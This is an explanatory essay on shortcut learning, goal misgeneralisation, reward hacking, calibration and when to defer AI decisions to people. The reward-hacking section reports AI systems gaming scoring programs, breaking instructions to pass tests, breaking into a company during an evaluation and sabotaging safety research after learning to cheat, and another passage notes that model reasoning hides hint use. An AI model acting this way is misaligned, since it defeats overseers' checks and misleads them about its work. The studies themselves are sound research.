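Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared several remedies on this and three other datasets:

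| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Contradictions between sentences | Toxic online comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The second method cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this discards 95 per cent of the data and leaves 224 images, yet the model does better on the worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the data but gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the largest error.

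The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline, since a weak one makes any remedy look better. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a much larger improvement from Group DRO on Waterbirds, from 74.9 to 91.4 per cent, mainly because its figure for ordinary training is lower. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) puts ordinary training lower still, at 62.6 per cent. Average accuracy in the first of these papers fell from 98.1 to 93.5 per cent, because a model that gives up a useful cue does worse wherever that cue still works.

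These methods require someone to know the shortcut and label the groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels matter most when choosing between finished models. When models were chosen without them, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that a new method that uses labels only to choose between models matches several that also use them in training.

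Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested remedies for learned shortcuts on datasets that were small and had very few exceptions to the pattern, as is common in medicine. An automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly, and there were too few exceptions to choose reliably between models. The most consistent remedy was to generate altered images that broke the pattern and add them to the training data. Bender had helped to develop that remedy, so an independent test would be useful. Methods that rebalance existing groups could not have repaired the early COVID-19 collections, which contained no exceptions.

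### Shortcuts in language models

A language model's training text is too large and varied for anyone to list its groups, so researchers look for shortcuts by changing the questions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues found that models associate grammatical patterns with topics. A model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is may give the same answer to a meaningless string of words with the same pattern. The researchers found signs of this in GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and smaller models they trained themselves.

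In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising a familiar answer. But the changed questions may also be harder for anyone, because they require ruling out every other option.

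A model's written reasoning does not reliably show when it has used a shortcut. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced both and may have different weaknesses.

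### The coin at the end of the level

Relying on the wrong feature leads a classifier to give a wrong label, but it can lead an agent to carry out a long series of competent actions towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

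This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would have lost its skill instead. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right".

"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything. The learned goal was not simply "go right", because the agent reached the moved coin more often than it would have if it couldn't see the coin. In a related maze game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, although nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered.

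A third game is less ambiguous. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The coin game needs far fewer exceptions than the cow photographs because the coin always brings the reward, so going right earns less as soon as the coin is somewhere else. But as with the hospitals, the designer has to know which variation is missing.

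### When the score itself is the problem

In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each scoop of dirt could empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. The CoinRun agent scores badly in the new levels, whereas the robot scores well and leaves the floor dirty. Training the robot in more varied rooms would not fix this, because the fault is in the score. The US health program that predicted spending instead of illness had a similar fault, although it only made predictions and did not act to raise a score.

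*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of mainly software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set.

Detecting a hack usually requires someone to judge what the task's author intended. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoided this by giving models programming tasks whose automatic checks contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of tasks in one version of the benchmark. The tasks were designed to tempt models, so this figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

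METR's 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the problem has continued in newer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later reported that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored.

Reward hacking in training can also lead to wrong goals elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests and tried to sabotage a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model was still rewarded for cheating and still cheated, but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

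### Will capable systems fail consistently?

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could do more damage than an incompetent one. If such errors dominate, the main danger from capable systems will be that they consistently pursue the wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues instead forecast inconsistent failures, more like industrial accidents.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as consistent. Suppose an agent cheats in three of every ten attempts at a task, always in the same way, and does the task properly the rest of the time. Its error-incoherence is 70 per cent by the squared-error measure because its attempts differ from one another, even though all of its errors go in the same direction. High error-incoherence is therefore compatible with a systematic tendency that appears only some of the time.

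The two sides have also studied different environments. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks where, in their view, training had rewarded the right goal. The studies of shortcuts and reward hacking deliberately used environments where a system could be rewarded for relying on a wrong feature or exploiting a flawed score. These studies show that capable systems can make such errors, but not what share of all failures they account for. On METR's broader set of tasks, o3 failed far more often than it cheated, so most of its failures there had other causes.

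Current evidence supports predictions about specific conditions better than a general forecast. Consistent errors are most likely where using a shortcut or maximizing a flawed score reliably worked in training. Inconsistent errors are most likely where a model has the right goal but loses track during a long task. Even a rare consistent error can do a lot of harm if someone can find it and trigger it repeatedly, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo.

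## When to rely on a machine's decision in high-stakes use

A hospital, bank or court that has a machine's answer can act on it or pass the case to a person. Acting makes sense only if the expected cost of the machine's errors is lower than the cost of deferring. Suppose an error costs 100, a deferral costs 5 in the reviewer's time, and the reviewer is always right. If the machine's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p). This is below 5 only if p is above 0.95. In general,

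act if p > 1 − (cost of deferring / cost of an error)

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a proof that, for yes-or-no tasks, any other threshold has a higher expected cost.

The rule depends on the true probability that the machine is right, but a user usually sees only its stated confidence. Suppose the stated confidence is 97 per cent for a group of cases, but the machine is right in only about 88 per cent of them. A user who follows the rule will act, expecting to lose 3 per case, but will lose about 12, compared with 5 if they had deferred.

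### Reviewers make mistakes too

Few reviewers are always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for an AI agent that can hand its work to a more reliable one, and the same formula applies to a human reviewer:

act if p > reviewer's accuracy − (cost of deferring / cost of an error)

If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 95 to 85 per cent. Deferring then costs 5 for the reviewer's time and 10 for the reviewer's mistakes, or 15 in total. Acting on the machine's decision costs 12, so it is now the better choice, even though the machine is as overconfident as before.

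Refusing to use a machine therefore has a cost, which the studies of bail judges and heart-attack tests suggest can be large. If a machine really is right 97 per cent of the time, sending it 1,000 cases costs 3,000 in errors, while sending them to this reviewer costs 15,000.

The reviewer's accuracy has to be measured on the cases that the machine would defer. These may also be harder than average for people, in which case the 90 per cent is too high, or they may be easy for people, because different things are often difficult for people and machines.

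The rule also minimises only the average loss, so a hundred scattered mistakes count the same as one mistake that a machine repeats on a hundred similar patients. A hospital that particularly wants to avoid repeated mistakes should set a higher threshold.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A machine is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. To check this, testers sort its answers into groups by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

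expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the gap)

Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

If the machine in the example gives 97 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error is 0.09 and its Brier score is about 0.114. Stating 88 per cent instead would reduce the Brier score only to 0.106, but would lead the user to defer to the reviewer, which cuts the cost per case from 12 to 5 if the reviewer is always right. A small difference in a calibration score can matter a lot near the threshold. Users should check calibration on the answers they would act on, as well as the average over all answers.

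Confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. The AUROC can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as it did for the sepsis alerts.

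Developers can often improve calibration after training. In temperature scaling, they divide a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and choose the constant that works best on held-back cases. A constant above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its answers.

This correction works only while new cases resemble the held-back ones. In the earlier disease example, confidence that was right for the clinic's patients was far too high in the screening programme. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew, including for networks that had been well calibrated on familiar cases.

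### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a machine answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and defers the other cases to a reviewer. Suppose a laboratory tests a program on 1,000 held-back tissue samples. The program answers 600, gets 12 of them wrong and defers 400. At the original costs of 100 per error and 5 per review, and with a reviewer who makes no errors, the total is 12 × 100 + 400 × 5 = 3,200, compared with 5,000 for deferring everything.

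If the laboratory fixed the threshold before seeing these samples, it can be 95 per cent confident that the program's error rate on new accepted samples is at most about 3.2 per cent. This bound assumes that the new samples come independently from the same distribution as the test samples.

The guarantee covers accepted samples on average, so it can hold even when the threshold is badly chosen. Suppose 8 of the 12 errors were among the 100 least confident samples that the program accepted. Acting on those 100 cost 800, while deferring them would have cost 500. A threshold high enough to defer them would have reduced the total cost to 2,900. The laboratory should check the new threshold on fresh samples, because it chose that threshold after seeing the results.

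### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Suppose a program assigns a probability to each possible skin disease. The developers take 99 past patients with known diagnoses and record the probability that the program gave to each patient's actual disease. The fifth-lowest of these figures might be 8 per cent. For a new patient, the program then lists every disease it considers at least 8 per cent likely.

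The list will include the right disease at least 95 per cent of the time. If the new patient is like the other 99, the probability the program assigns to her actual disease is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The list leaves out her disease only if that probability is among the five lowest, which has at most a 5 per cent chance. This holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor program will produce long lists.

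The argument requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the new patients come from another hospital or a later year, the new figure may no longer be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

A hospital could act whenever the list contains a single disease, but the 95 per cent guarantee does not apply to those patients separately. Suppose the program gives a single disease for 500 of 1,000 patients and the right disease is missing from 50 lists. If all 50 are single-disease lists, the hospital will be wrong for 10 per cent of the 500 patients. To set its deferral rule, the hospital has to separately measure the error rate among the cases on which the machine acts.

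### Can language models predict their own success?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs. A model earned $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. They chose jobs that each model could do half the time, so a model that accepted every job would break even on average. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would average 50 cents per job offered.

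Every model overestimated its chances of success. The models' choices were roughly rational given those estimates, unlike those of Gemma 2, which often worked out the best action and then took another. Better estimates would have led to better decisions. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more after seeing some of their attempts fail, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned about nothing.

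The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning in this experiment because otherwise a model could have solved the job before stating its confidence. In a separate test on longer software repairs, models that reasoned were no better at predicting success than those that didn't. The Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked.

Later studies found overconfidence in newer models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge their own repairs to 100 difficult software problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it judged itself at least 50% likely to settle. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers.

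| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answers given with at least 90% confidence | 98.5% | 83% |

The last row closely resembles the example at the start of this section. If each error means a loss of 100, a user who trusted the stated confidence would expect to lose 1.5 per answer but would actually lose about 17. GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90 per cent confidence in nearly all its answers, so a confidence threshold would have sent few of them to a person.

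The result for the conjectures is partly a selection effect. As with Seldin's archers, the problems the model rated most promising will include many that it overrated. But a researcher might select problems the same way, by asking such a model which ones are worth attempting.

Confidence can be much better calibrated on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.169 for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.053 for the one person tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76 per cent of the time, whereas most of the repairs failed, so a model that always stated 80 per cent confidence would look well calibrated on these questions and badly overconfident on the repairs. However, Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score of 0.103 was well below the 0.18 it would have got by always stating 76 per cent, so its confidence helped to separate right answers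 from wrong ones.

That separation was weak for the software repairs, where the models' judgements had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than guessing. Telling a model to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction worked even better, nearly eliminating the calibration error. But such a correction doesn't change the ranking of the repairs, so most would get a probability near 35 per cent, and a person would have to check nearly all of them under the 95 per cent rule.

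Asking several models does not replace this check. When the three models predicted success before seeing a repair, they agreed on 87 per cent of the problems, but only 13 per cent of their shared predictions were right.

Weak confidence estimates can still help when reviewers have limited time. A team that can check only 20 answers out of 100 can use them to pick the most doubtful ones without knowing the exact probability that each is correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for such ranking but needs recalibration before it can be treated as a probability.

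Training can also improve a model's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of household tasks in a text game. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The model learned mainly to predict which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a model is more useful for deciding whether to start a task than for deciding when to interrupt one.

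### When people and machines decide together

An organisation can show a person the machine's answer in every case and let her decide, instead of sending her only some cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments broadly like this. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

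In one group of experiments, AI alone was 73 per cent accurate at identifying fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with AI. At identifying birds, AI alone was 73 per cent accurate, people alone 81 per cent, and people with AI 90 per cent. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

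Choosing the better performer after seeing the results slightly inflates the benchmark, because some of that performer's lead may be luck. The loss also varied with the date of the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as language models, and almost entirely different studies. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on far fewer results, because only 171 of the 1,955 included AI working alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different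 parts of the work, although this might reflect other differences between the experiments.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each case by whether the person, the machine and the final decision were right. It follows from their definitions that

accuracy together − accuracy of machine = share of machine errors corrected − share of right machine answers overturned

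where both shares are out of all cases. The hotel-review participants scored 4 points below the AI, so they must have overturned its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Good oversight therefore depends on recognising the machine's mistakes, and being accurate on average does not guarantee this. In seven sets of clinical data, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people may correct a machine less when it is much better than they are.

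### Trusting a machine on the wrong tasks

People also have to decide which tasks to give a machine, often after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people a model's answer to one question and asked how likely the model was to answer another correctly. They collected almost 19,000 responses and trained a program on them to predict people's expectations. They compared those expectations with the answers of eight models.

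In one study, people who saw Llama 2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it got wrong. A strong model can cause more mistakes of this kind than a weak one, because its successes encourage people to use it more widely. Of the eight models studied, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed only 50 per cent confidence before relying on a model, but worst when they needed 99 per cent. However, scores at 99 per cent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all the models are now old. The study is therefore better evidence that such mistakes happen than that stronger models are riskier overall.

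A machine's mistakes can also put people off using it for tasks it does well. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed. Participants received a useful rule for one crop but had to work out the other themselves. They could delegate either prediction to an AI system after seeing its record on both crops.

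For the easier crop, the AI made the best possible predictions, and almost everyone would have gained by delegating to it. Participants delegated 46 per cent of the time when the AI was also good at the harder crop, but only 35 per cent when it made large errors on the harder crop. They had already seen its good record on the easier crop, so those errors gave them little reason to avoid using it for the easier crop.

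The effect sometimes went the other way. In one version of the experiment, participants delegated the harder crop 82 per cent of the time when the AI was bad at the easier one, and 71 per cent when it was good at both. Telling users about a machine's weaknesses may therefore change how much they rely on it for other tasks, in a direction that is hard to predict.

### Reducing over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, including when the person would have been right alone. Harvard's engineering school describes two experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. For each decision, an adaptive system chose whether to show a full recommendation, give only part of an explanation or withhold the answer, taking into account the participant's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking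 hard, and the AI's confidence.

Participants using a system trained to maximise accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, they did better than either people or the AI alone. This is promising evidence that the timing of advice matters, but the patients were fictional and the participants worked online. A busy doctor might get annoyed with a system that sometimes withholds its answer and stop using it.

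### Testing before and after release

A buyer first needs to test a machine on local cases, because the published accuracy may come from different patients, equipment or definitions. The machine's answers should not affect anyone's treatment during the test. Mass General Brigham tested the revised sepsis model this way. Even a short test can be informative. If the machine makes no errors on 59 independent cases, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 cases without an error.

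A program can be accurate overall but perform badly for a subgroup. Suppose a tenth of patients are children, and a program states 96 per cent confidence for every patient but is right for 99 per cent of adults and 69 per cent of children. It is right for 96 per cent of patients overall, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, acting on every answer costs an average of 4 per patient. Sending only the children's cases to a perfect reviewer would reduce this to 1.40. The buyer needs enough test cases from each subgroup to discover such differences.

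Tests should also count the most harmful errors separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether they make up most of the machine's errors. Suppose missing a serious illness counts as a loss of 100, treating a healthy patient as a loss of 10, and asking a doctor who is always right as a loss of 2. The machine should send a patient home only if the chance of illness is below 2 per cent, and it can start treatment if the chance is above 80 per cent. The doctor should decide the cases in between.

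After release, reviewers have to keep checking cases that the machine decided alone. If they see only the cases it defers to them, they may never learn that its other decisions have got worse. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases a month and a person checks a random 200 of them. If its accuracy fell from 97 to 88 per cent, the sample would contain about 24 errors instead of 6. At 5 per case, the checks would cost 1,000 a month. The fall in accuracy would cause 900 extra errors a month, which at 100 each would cost 90,000.

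### Legal duties on accuracy, updates and oversight

The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15 will require developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could report high overall accuracy for a system that does badly in a particular hospital or bank. The Act also requires developers to monitor their systems after release.

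In the United States, a company that sells regulated medical software normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what could go wrong. For example, a company might get approval to retrain a program on images from new scanners, as long as each version passes the agreed tests. Under the EU Act, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment similarly don't need a new one. These arrangements make it easier to correct a program once someone notices that its environment has changed.

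Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its answers and stop it. Buçinca argues that many such rules rest on an unstated assumption that adding a human decision-maker will reduce errors.

The meta-analyses give good reason to test this assumption for each system, especially where the machine is more accurate than its overseers. Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy, such as giving a rejected loan applicant someone to appeal to. But an organisation that relies on overseers to catch errors should measure how many they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.
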